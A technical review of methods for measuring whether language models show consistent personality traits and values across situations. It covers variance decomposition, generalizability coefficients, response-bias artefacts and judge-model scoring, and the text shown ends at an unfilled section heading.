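The models in that study are now old. Kovač's research group, the Flowers Team, has since published the *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which covers 31 openly available models, the newest from spring 2025. Three of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, have rank-order figures of about .81. Mixtral, which ranked first in 2024, scores .28.

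These numbers aren't directly comparable with the paper's because the test has changed. The Flowers Team explain that the leaderboard uses 50 new personas and gives each a different conversation topic, whereas the paper gave them all the same one. Some conversations start from Reddit posts, and the contexts run to as many as 6,000 tokens. The new test is probably harder, since Mixtral did better on the old one. The rise from .28 to .81 on the same test is therefore a real improvement, and it is no longer true that every model falls short of the human rank-order figures. However, the leaderboard has no ipsative measure and doesn't track how the rank order changes as a conversation lengthens, so it can't show whether the drift towards a neutral profile has gone away.

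Size seems to help within the Llama family, where models with one billion, eight billion and 70 billion parameters score .02, .55 and .81. It does not help everywhere, since the largest Qwen3 model on the list scores slightly lower than one with eight billion parameters, and Microsoft's phi-4 scores only .10. The leaderboard also checks whether items that should measure the same value go together, as they do in people. The best model has a fit index of .845, below the .90 usually considered acceptable. Its personas keep their order, but it is less certain that the scores used to order them measure Schwartz's ten values.

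Under the definition of a trait used so far, the more relevant test treats each model as an individual. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) did this with twenty fairly recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 224 short dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and three experts screened them. The researchers scored how often a model chose the more secular option or the one that favours personal freedom over obedience. They varied the topic and the model's role, such as advising someone or judging someone else's actions. Eleven of the models also took the test in Russian and at a second sampling temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but in every comparison the order of the models agreed across conditions more than chance would predict. The models therefore showed rank-order consistency without mean-level consistency.

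Beating chance is a weak test, though, and the design allows another explanation. The two options always appeared in the same order, and the one that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where an automatic check could identify it. A model with a slight preference for second options would score high in every role and language, and would keep its rank, even if it had no values. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but the pilot's size is not in the records. They plan to repeat the test with the options reversed.

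Ipsative figures for recent models are much higher, but they can depend on how widely the ranked options differ. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes while working on different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. They used the choices to rank 50 outcomes by each model's preference in each task. A model's rankings correlated at .96 on average between tasks. But the outcomes ranged from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and almost any two rankings that put a cure above a war will correlate highly. Among the 14 outcomes about saving or prolonging human lives in different regions, the correlation for one Qwen model fell to .42 between its two most different tasks.

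In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers ranked nine models on emotions and Big Five traits in free text written for five different contexts. The mean Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings, was .66. W runs from 0 to 1, but for m unrelated rankings it is about 1/m, here .20, so .66 is less impressive than it looks. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or just under .6. The median difference between models was also only 0.3 percentage points, so a reader would be unlikely to notice which model ranked first.

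## Dividing the variance among model, situation, interaction and noise

Correlations compare situations two at a time, so a test with 20 situations produces 190 correlations. Psychologists also have a method that uses all the scores at once. It divides the total variation into a part due to differences between individuals, a part due to differences between situations, and a part due to neither.

The method starts from an equation for a single score. If x_msr is the warmth of model m in situation s on rerun r, then

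x_msr = μ + a_m + b_s + c_ms + e_msr.

The grand mean, μ, is the average over all models and situations. The model effect, a_m, is model m's average minus the grand mean, and the situation effect, b_s, is the average of all models in situation s minus the grand mean. The model-by-situation interaction, c_ms, is what remains of model m's average in situation s after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. Noise, e_msr, is the difference between one reply and the average of many reruns of the same input.

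In the invented warmth scores, model A scored 7 in small talk. The grand mean is 5. Model A averages 4 over its four tasks, one point below the grand mean, while small talk averages 6 over the three models, one point above it. These effects cancel, so the equation predicts a 5, and the two extra points must be interaction or noise. In negotiation, the same equation predicts a 3, but model A scored 1.

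In *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, Lakey (2016) applies this subtraction to people. A woman may be more anxious at funerals than she usually is, and more anxious than most people are at funerals. Endler and Hunt measured such patterns in 22 samples by asking people how anxious they would be in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons. The person accounted for 8% of the variance, the situation for 7% and the interaction for 17%. For the Big Five, a study of Dutch and Italian students found about 12% for each. A replication found about 20% for the person, 12% for the situation and 20% for the interaction. In all these results, the interaction was at least as large as the person's share, which is what personality tests usually aim to measure.

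### Why the same input has to run more than once

Suppose model A wrote only one reply in small talk, and it was warm. The model may reliably be warm there, or the program may have happened to pick a friendly opening word that time. With one reply per model and situation, the interaction c_ms and the noise e_msr appear only as a sum, so no calculation can separate them. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) therefore treats them as a single component in such designs. Reruns make it possible to separate them because the noise changes from one rerun to the next while the interaction stays the same.

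Language models are easy to rerun on the same input, but researchers often don't do it. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) combines every patient with every model, prompt template and format, but has only one observation per combination, so it can't separate the interaction among all four from error.

Reruns also help only if the analysis includes an interaction term. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) uses repeated prompts but estimates only main effects, and it warns that the residual is therefore not "pure repeat noise". *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, uses its repeats to estimate all four parts of the variance. In separate analyses of each model, repeated trials of the same scenario varied more than the scenarios did on all nine measures.

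### The score table, step by step

The invented scores for small talk, tutoring, negotiation and code review were 7, 4, 1 and 4 for model A, 3, 4, 5 and 4 for model B, and 8, 7, 6 and 7 for model C. Their squared distances from the grand mean of 5 add up to 46. The models' averages are 4, 4 and 7, and their squared distances from the grand mean add up to 6. Each average covers four scores, so the sum of squares for model is 4 × 6 = 24. The task averages are 6, 5, 4 and 5, and their squared distances add up to 2. Each covers three scores, so the sum of squares for task is 3 × 2 = 6. The remaining 16 comes entirely from models A and B in small talk and negotiation, where each score is two points from the value predicted from the model and task averages.

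| Source (invented scores) | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 24 | 52% | 2 | 12 | 2.33 |
| Task | 6 | 13% | 3 | 2 | −0.22, set to 0 |
| Remainder | 16 | 35% | 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Total | 46 | 100% | 11 | | |

The shares describe these three models in these four tasks. A tester usually wants to know about other tasks too, and therefore treats the models and tasks as random samples from larger sets, which statisticians call random effects. The sums of squares then need a correction, because averages differ partly by chance. Interaction and noise could give even three models with identical tendencies somewhat different averages.

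To make the correction, one first divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences behind it. This gives the mean squares in the table. One then subtracts the remainder's mean square and divides by the number of scores behind each average:

model component = (12 − 2.67) / 4 = 2.33

task component = (2 − 2.67) / 3 = −0.22.

The estimate is negative because the task averages differ even less than the remainder alone would lead us to expect. Since a variance cannot be negative, researchers commonly set such an estimate to zero, though Shavelson and Webb note that this introduces some bias. The task accounts for 13% of the sum of squares but then has no estimated variance, so a share of the sum of squares can be a poor guide to situations in general.

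### The generalizability coefficient

A buyer who has tested a model in k tasks wants to know how well its average reflects the average over all the tasks the tester might have chosen. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, answers with a coefficient between 0 and 1:

G_k = model component / (model component + remainder / k).

For one task, the invented scores give 2.33 / (2.33 + 2.67) = 0.47. For the average of four tasks, they give 2.33 / (2.33 + 0.67) = 0.78. The same formula explains why Epstein found stable averages where Mischel found low correlations. The 0.47 is lower than the average correlation of 0.58 between pairs of tasks because correlations rescale every task to the same spread. Without that rescaling, small talk and negotiation count for more because the models' scores vary more on them, and these are the two tasks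 whose scores disagree.

If reruns have separated the interaction from the noise, the coefficient for n situations with r reruns each becomes

G = model component / (model component + interaction / n + noise / (n·r)).

Adding situations reduces both the interaction and the noise in a model's average score, while adding reruns reduces only the noise. Suppose each score in the table comes from a single reply, and reruns show that 2.00 of the remainder is noise and 0.67 is interaction. One reply from each of four tasks then measures the models' general warmth slightly better, with a coefficient of 0.78, than a hundred replies from one task, with a coefficient of 0.77.

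The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the model component divided by the total variance. Here it is also 0.47, because the task component is zero. When that component is larger, the two figures differ. A buyer choosing the warmer of two models should leave the task component out, as G does, because it shifts both models' scores equally. A shop that wants every reply to score at least 5 has to include it. Researchers use the name ICC for both versions, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) finds an ICC of about 0.27 in human Reddit posts, but the remaining variance still includes measurement noise, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes.

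### How the choice of models and situations changes the answer

If the tester had used only tutoring and code review, each model would have received the same score in both, and the coefficient for one task would have been 1.00. If the tester had given the same models only small talk and negotiation, the model component would have been negative and the coefficient would have been 0.

The choice of models matters as much. Dropping model C leaves two models that both average 4, so the coefficient falls to 0. Dropping model B instead gives 0.76. Adding a model trained to be rude would raise the model component and make warmth look like a stronger trait, even though the other models had not changed.

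The same thing happens in real tests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three harnesses (software that runs a model as an agent). The benchmarks measure different properties, so the study tests whether "safety" behaves like one broad trait.

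In 60,112 single responses, the benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance, the model-by-benchmark interaction for 1.9% and the model for 1.5%. Most of the rest was variance among responses from the same combination of model, benchmark and harness, which includes both noise and differences between questions. Gringras averaged the responses within each combination and estimated the generalizability coefficient of a model's overall safety score at 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88).

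Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. Projecting the original mix to twelve benchmarks and eight harnesses gave 0.51. None of these figures is precise, because the main analysis had to drop one model, leaving five. Shavelson and Webb call unstable variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory, and the interval here, which runs from useless to very good, is an example.

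Gringras also found an interaction between model and harness. One harness splits a question into parts and sends them to separate calls of the model. On average it hardly changed the rate of non-sycophantic answers, but it lowered the rate by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 for Llama 4.

### Personas in police scenarios

A situational judgment test describes a realistic problem at work and offers several reasonable responses. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, built such a test for police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, and a language model produced thousands of variations. Each scenario offers six courses of action, one for each trait in HEXACO, a trait model similar to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. The researchers had language models answer as invented police officers, each with a life history and one of eight styles,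 such as the tough cop or the lazy avoider. The individuals in this study are therefore personas, and the variance result doesn't measure how models differ from one another.

The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in answers and the persona for 3.75%. The persona's share is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because randomly shuffling the persona labels rarely produced a share as large (p = 0.002).

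The remaining 57.3% of the variance mixes persona-by-scenario interaction with noise. The researchers collected five answers for each combination of persona and scenario, which could have separated the interaction from the noise, but they kept only the most frequent answer. They call the persona's share a conservative lower bound on persona-related behaviour, because an officer who is gentle with juveniles and harsh with colleagues adds to the interaction but not to the average. That is reasonable, but the share is not a lower bound on how consistent the personas are across scenarios.

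Yost and colleagues also argue that the residual is not random noise, because only 5.3% of the combinations had a tie for the most frequent answer. This is weak evidence. If a model picks one option 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, five answers can never tie, yet the less likely option will be the most frequent answer in about 32% of sets. The personas' trait scores agreed well across reruns, with ICCs above 0.86. But each score summarises answers to many scenarios, so it can be stable even when the individual answers are not.

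The scale is a more basic problem. Variance is calculated from numbers, but the six courses of action have no natural order. The study's main statistical model codes them from 0 to 5 in the alphabetical order of their traits. The variance analysis apparently uses the same codes, since its total variance is 2.40 and the average rates at which personas chose each trait would give about 2.37 with that coding. Agreeableness is therefore one step from conscientiousness and five from openness only because of the alphabet. A different order could change all three shares, so 38.9% and 3.75% are rough indications at best.

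Even taken at face value, the small persona share would not rule out a stable ranking of personas. The persona component is 0.090 and the residual is 1.378, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.06 for one scenario and 0.87 for an average over 100 scenarios. A single decision by the tough cop would be almost useless for predicting his next one, but averaging 100 of his decisions would rank him fairly reliably among the other officers.

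### Ten models rating words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) kept their reruns separate in *Machine individuality*. They had ten openly available models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales from psychological research, including how exciting, concrete, funny, and masculine or feminine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at a sampling temperature of 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The words take the place of situations, so the analysis has the same four parts as the equation for warmth.

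Kriegmair and Wulff use "Trait" for the part of a rating that all the models share, for example that "explosion" is an exciting word. In this report's terms, that part is the situation effect, and it does not describe a model's traits.

| Part of the score | Name in *Machine individuality* | Average share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Situation (the word) | Trait, or shared consensus | 32.1% |
| Model-by-situation interaction | Idiosyncrasy | 16.9% |
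| Model and noise together | Bias (directional) and residual | 51.0% |

Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. To check that the method does not produce false interactions, the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated ratings that contained no interaction. The false interaction stayed below 0.033% of the variance.

They also tested whether a model's unusual ratings on different scales are related. For each scale, they predicted a model's unusual ratings from its unusual ratings on the other 13 scales, then repeated the prediction with other models' unusual ratings. On average, a model's own unusual ratings explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as those of other models. This is good evidence that the interaction contains a pattern specific to each model.

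Rating a word such as "nurse" as feminine is not the same as expressing a trait such as warmth or rudeness towards someone, though. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist when words appear in a context, and whether they predict any behaviour. The study also used only one prompt wording for each scale, so its five reruns cannot show whether a model's odd rating comes from the word or from the way the prompt asked about it. Brennan (2022) discusses this problem, which arises whenever a design includes only one version of something that could have varied.

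The "Bias" term can reflect either a response style or a trait, and the equation cannot distinguish the two. Kriegmair and Wulff interpret it as a response style, because a model that gives high numbers to every word is probably showing how it uses the scale. In the warmth example, the same term is the trait itself, since we call a model warm if it is warmer than others in every situation. But if a second language model rates the replies for warmth and gives long ones higher scores, a model that writes long replies may get a high model effect without being any warmer.

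### Why a large situation share is compatible with traits

Models can differ consistently in a trait even when the situation share is large, because all the models may shift together. People often misread a large situation share as evidence that models have no traits. Suppose three models score 9, 8 and 7 for warmth in small talk, and 3, 2 and 1 in negotiation. The situation accounts for 93% of the sum of squares and the model for 7%. The models keep the same order in both situations, and because the remainder is zero, the generalizability coefficient for a single situation is 1.00.

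The situation share also grows when the tester picks more extreme situations. If the tester adds a message from a grieving customer and all three models become warmer by the same amount, the situation share rises, although the models differ from one another as much as before. Showing that models lack a general trait of warmth therefore requires comparing the model component with the interaction and the noise. In the police test, the scenario's 38.9% share is likewise not evidence against the personas having stable tendencies. One decision is hard to predict from another because the residual is about fifteen times the size of the persona component.

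## Real variation and artefacts of measurement

A model that agrees with almost any statement will score high for warmth on a questionnaire whose items all describe a warm person. It will probably score high again after small talk, a maths lesson and a negotiation. A variance analysis would then indicate a stable trait, although none of the model's answers depended on warmth. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a tester words a question slightly differently in each situation, the results may show large differences between situations that come entirely from the wording.

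### How a response bias imitates a trait

In psychology, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that puts the effect in people at around 10%. Other response biases include favouring the low end of a scale and usually choosing the option labelled B.

The usual protection is balanced keying, in which a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item such as "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool" indicates less. The tester flips the answers to the reverse-keyed items before averaging, so a 2 out of 5 becomes a 4.

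Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the two kinds of item to work out how much of the difference between models is response bias. They assume that respondent i answers item j with

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with a trait level of 4 and no bias gives "I worry about things" a 4 and "I keep my cool" a 2. A model with a neutral trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 gives both items a 4, so its answer to the first item is the same as the anxious person's.

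Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, are then

F_i = θ_i + b_i and R_i = 2m − θ_i + b_i.

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, so across respondents

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ².

The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse means is negative if they differ mostly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means. It is positive if they differ mostly in bias, because those who tend to agree have high means on both. When trait and bias are independent, each mean has variance σ_θ² + σ_b², so the correlation is ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²), and bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

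Meyer and colleagues applied this test to the answers of 20,993 people and 56 instruction-tuned models on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The correlations ranged from −0.69 (agreeableness) to −0.82 (neuroticism) in people, and from +0.61 (agreeableness) to +0.81 (extraversion) in the models. The bias thus accounted for 9 to 16% of the variance between people and 81 to 90% of the variance between models.

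The result holds without the five models that gave the same number to every item. The correlations are then +0.55 to +0.74, which corresponds to a bias share of about 78 to 87%. Language models also handle negation poorly, which could affect the many reverse-keyed items that contain a "not", but leaving those items out changed the correlations by 0.08 at most.

Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise finds some models strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no". Because these biases differ between models, rather than raising or lowering all their scores together, they can be mistaken for differences in personality.

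### Reliable scores without a trait

Testers normally check a questionnaire by measuring whether answers to its items are consistent with one another. To see how response bias affects this check, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments. Some of the added measures are choice tasks. A lottery task can be balanced too, by labelling the risky option A in some problems and B in others.

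The correlation between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and the agreement among its items was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. When an instrument had few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of a scale's reliability, was 0.85 to 0.96 for these instruments, which most psychologists would take as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

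Bias can also create false rank-order consistency. In one study, a model's bias kept its direction and size fairly well from one questionnaire to another, but less well from questionnaires to choice tasks. Two unbalanced questionnaires could therefore rank models in a similar order because the same models favour high numbers on both. The stable order of models on the GYROval dilemmas may come from a similar bias.

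The choice of items can even determine what a model appears to be like. The invented model that gives a 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" has a neuroticism score of 4 on the forward-keyed item and 2 on the reverse-keyed item. With both, it scores a neutral 3, because

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

cancels the bias. The other half of the calculation, (F + R)/2 − m, gives the bias itself, here +1.

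These results are strong evidence against ranking models by an unbalanced questionnaire, but they don't show that models have no traits. The 81 to 90% is a share of the differences between models, so even a modest bias could produce a high figure if the models barely differed in the trait. The format also matters, because the models chose a number or a labelled option rather than conversing freely. The interaction that Kriegmair and Wulff found in word ratings is also hard to attribute to a uniform bias, because their analysis separates that bias out.

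The sample also limits the conclusion, because 46 of the 56 models are open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The larger open models had only slightly less bias, and none of the correlations with size was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate how much of the difference between leading models is due to bias.

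### Items that reveal the trait they measure

Balanced keying doesn't help if a model recognises which trait an item measures. "Has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness, and a model trained to be agreeable can give the agreeable answer to every such item, including the reversed ones. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this explanation on eight open models.

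One study measured how strongly each model's answers grouped by trait. On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variance in a model's answers, where random grouping would give about 9%. The researchers then reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share fell to 24%, with declines in all eight models. On a values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, with declines in only five models, so the evidence there is weaker.

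The rewritten item may also be a worse measure of extraversion, because it describes one annoying habit that a sociable person could reasonably deny having. The drop would be more convincing if people's answers to the new items still grouped by trait.

Song's 49% is compatible with the near-zero agreement that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced instruments, because Song and colleagues compared the items within one model, while Meyer and colleagues asked whether models keep their order from item to item. A profile that all models share can produce agreement within each model without a stable order between models, just as it can produce ipsative consistency without rank-order consistency.

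Song and colleagues built a second profile from the probabilities that a model assigned to prepared answers to real users' questions. A model's values ranked similarly on two values questionnaires, with an average correlation of .74, but the correlation between the longer questionnaire and the probability profile was only .31. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the probability of a text depends heavily on its length and phrasing. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length. A model's consistency between two questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that it will show the same priorities when it answers users.

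### Instability from order and wording

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran PERSIST, the largest study of false inconsistency, on 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. The models gave more than 2 million answers to two questionnaires with 71 items in total, one measuring the Big Five and the other manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. For each item, the researchers computed the standard deviation of a model's answers over up to 250 runs.

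| Change | Kind of change | Spread of a model's answers to one item |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the questions | Preceding text | Above 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, even in models with over 400 billion parameters |
| Paraphrased questions | Wording | Larger than from reordering in 4 large models; no clear difference in 19 smaller ones |
| Items adapted to chatbots | Wording and content | No clear difference from the original items |
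| Earlier questions and answers kept in the context | Preceding text | Larger in 19 models below 50 billion parameters; smaller in 4 larger ones |
| Reasoning before each answer | How the model runs | Larger |
| Assigned persona | Situation, or a different individual | Smaller for a Buddhist monk and a teacher; larger for a person with schizophrenia; no clear difference for an antisocial person |

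Whether a standard deviation of 0.3 is a problem depends on how the answers are used. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has this spread. A Big Five score in this questionnaire averages about nine items, so if the items varied independently, the spread of the score would be only about 0.1. The variation is a greater concern when a model's character is judged from a single answer.

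For most other comparisons, Tosato and colleagues report a direction and a significance test but no precise size, though their plots give a rough idea of it. The axis for the difference between paraphrasing and reordering runs from −0.2 to 0.2 points, and the axis for conversation history runs from −0.2 to 0.8. History therefore seems to matter far more than paraphrasing for some models.

When a tester asks each question in a fresh conversation with the sampling temperature at zero, the order of the questions can't influence the answers. Tosato and colleagues confirm that shuffling the questions adds variability only when earlier questions and answers stay in the context. A model that has just rated itself on "Is depressed, blue" may then answer "Is full of energy" differently. Because the preceding text is part of the situation, this is a response to the situation, though one that a tester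 would rarely want to measure.

In the history experiment, the preceding text consisted of other questionnaire items and the model's own one-digit answers, so the result is weak evidence of how consistent a model would be in a long conversation with a customer. The researchers interpret the smaller spread in large models as greater consistency. They may be right, but the spread could also be smaller because the model matches its answers to its earlier ones, in which case the answers are not independent measurements. With only four models, a two-sided signed-rank test across models can't give a p-value below 0.125. The value reported for the large models, below 0.001, must therefore come from counting individual questions, and it doesn't establish how general the effect is.

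The reasoning result may be partly sampling noise. For this experiment the researchers raised the temperature to 0.6, both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models work badly at zero. A model that writes several paragraphs before its answer makes many more random choices than one that writes a single digit, and any of them may change its reasoning. The order of the questions also changed each time. Without repeated runs in one fixed order, nobody can say how much of the added spread came from chance rather than question order.

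Tosato and colleagues show that questionnaire answers change when the surrounding text changes, and that neither greater model size nor better-adapted items remove the problem. These data don't support their broader conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. They also note that larger models give more extreme answers. A model that always answers 5 has no room to vary upwards, so some of the apparent gain in stability with size could be false consistency.

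A tester can use paraphrased questions to judge whether a change in a model's ratings is a situation effect. Suppose a model rates itself 4 on "Is outgoing, sociable" after small talk and 3 after a negotiation. If paraphrases of the question produce a 3 about as often after small talk, the lower rating is not evidence that the negotiation had an effect. Moving from small talk to negotiation changes the task, the partner and the goal, while paraphrasing changes none of these. To claim an effect of negotiation, the tester has to find a larger difference than paraphrasing produces.

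### What the scorer expects

Free replies avoid most problems with questionnaires, but they have to be scored, commonly by a program that counts words in categories such as positive emotion or by a judge model that rates the text against a scoring guide. Word counts don't take the situation into account, whereas a judge model is often given the situation and may rate a reply relative to what is normal there.

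Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the situation would rate a reply's warmth at y on a scale from 1 to 7. A judge that expects warmth E_s in situation s might instead give

score = 4 + y − E_s.

A judge may score warmth relative to what it expects in each situation, giving a 4 when a response matches its expectation. If it expects a 6 in small talk and a 3 in a negotiation, a model that writes at exactly those levels gets a 4 both times, which hides a real drop in warmth. A model that writes at 4 in both situations gets a 2 in small talk and a 5 in the negotiation, so it wrongly appears warmer in the negotiation. A judge can also err towards its expectation, for instance by reading a neutral sentence as friendly because the scoring instructions mention a friendly chat.

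A judge that applies the same expectation to every model distorts mean-level consistency but doesn't change the models' rank order, unless scores reach either end of the scale.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) scored the same dialogues with several methods, and two of them disagreed. In the word counts, agents with an agreeable persona scored about 10.3 for positive-emotion words and disagreeable ones about 4.6 in all four tasks, which ranged from ice-breaking to an angry dispute over a refund. In the scores from the judge, whose instructions described the task, the contrast between high-trait and low-trait personas was stronger in ice-breaking and a cooperative ranking task than in the dispute and a conversation with a distressed person.

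The judge's ratings aren't necessarily more accurate just because they varied more. The prompt described the dispute as a conflict, so the judge may have rated some harshness more leniently. The steady word counts are also odd, because angry people use fewer cheerful words, and a counter can detect that even if it ignores context. Either the agents' vocabulary hardly changed with the task, or the way the researchers computed the counts reduced the differences.

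In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), whether extraverted and introverted agents differed more in a negotiation or in ice-breaking depended on the measure. Word counts showed significant differences on 15 features in the negotiation and 11 in ice-breaking, while a personality detector showed a clearer contrast in ice-breaking. However, the number of features that pass a significance test is a crude measure of contrast.

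A scorer can also miss a difference. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), a judge model classed both an introverted and an extraverted agent as introverted. A researcher who relied on that judge would have reported that the persona made no difference.

Comparing a judge with people is useful, but the usual figures can overstate its accuracy. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that a judge's Big Five ratings were within one point of a human's in 88% of cases and identical in 62%. Two raters picking at random among 3, 4 and 5 would be within one point of each other 78% of the time. *PERSONA* (2026) offers better evidence. Three human experts and a second judge from another company rated 200 replies without knowing how strongly the researchers had pushed the model towards a trait, and the main judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at .91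 on average. But a judge can correlate highly with experts over a mixed set of replies and still be stricter in one situation than in another. Human raters may also share the judge's expectations.

### Checks for a study of consistency

A questionnaire needs as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones, and a choice test needs to put the warm option under each label equally often. For existing questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest the easier method of reversing the answer scale on half the items, but they haven't tested it. Judge models also give ratings, so they may have response biases too. To check for this, a tester can ask the judge how warm a reply is and, in a separate request, how cold it is. If the judge gives high ratings for both, it has a response bias.

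Rerunning a prompt averages out the randomness in a model's replies but not the effect of the prompt's wording, so paraphrases are needed too. Suppose a model's warmth varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 between paraphrases of a request and another 0.5 between reruns of the same paraphrase. With one reply per situation, these two sources alone give the difference between two situations a standard deviation of 1.0, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that the situations differ. Running a single wording 20 times in each situation lowers the figure only to 0.72, because the effect of that wording remains. Five paraphrases with four reruns each also take 20 replies but lower it to 0.35, which would make a one-point gap hard to attribute to wording and chance alone.

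A study also needs more than one scorer, preferably with different weaknesses. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two independent judge models and treats their scores as estimates of how a personality comes across. Knowing which condition produced a reply can bias both judges in the same way, so at least one scorer should not have that information. The judge in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) is given the dialogue and the trait to rate, but is not told whether the system had information about the user's personality.

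Hiding the situation from the judge is hard, because a reply that offers a 40% refund reveals the task. A tester can instead give the judge identical neutral replies, described as small talk in half of the trials and as part of a negotiation in the other half. Any difference in scores between the two halves would measure the effect of the judge's expectations, and the tester could compare it with the difference in the real data. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar test with authorship labels on research proposals. The labels changed the judges' scores, but the true author made no significant difference.

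## Consistency across tasks

Logs of agents at work avoid some of the problems with questionnaires because the model isn't asked to describe itself. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software called a harness carries out each step and returns the result. Many benchmark developers publish complete logs of these runs. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 of these logs and looked for tendencies that a model keeps when the task changes.

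The logs came from 21 benchmarks. The researchers threw out incomplete and very short runs, kept only models that had done at least two types of task, and drew at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. The 12 task types include software engineering, web browsing, office work, science and dialogue. The study treats the model's weights as the individual and the harness, including its system prompt, as part of the situation.

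### From logs to features

Zhao and colleagues described each run with 318 numerical features, 211 of which concern actions. For these, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to pick out up to three short quotations from each of the 947,383 steps and sort them into ten groups, such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting. They used these labels to compute how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which kinds share a step, which tend to follow which, and whether they come early or late in a run. The other 107 features come from LIWC-22, a program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as pronouns, positive emotion and certainty.

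Raw averages would be misleading because one model may have done mostly science and another mostly office work. The researchers therefore fitted an equation to each feature and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from every run. The equation is like the earlier one for warmth scores, but it has separate effects for task and harness and no model-by-task interaction. As a result, if one model plans unusually often only in science, the extra planning stays in its adjusted scores.

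A feature then had to pass three tests. To test stability within a task, the researchers split each model's runs on each task type into two random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. They corrected this correlation for the halved number of runs with the usual formula for the reliability of averages. The corrected value had to be at least 0.7, which corresponds to 0.54 before correction. To test consistency across tasks, they adapted a method from Epstein's work on people and correlated the models' averages on every pair of task types with at least four models in common. The mean of these correlations had to be at least 0.3. Finally, the ICC had to be at least 0.10, meaning at least a tenth of the variation left after the adjustment was between models.

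Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three.

### The six factors

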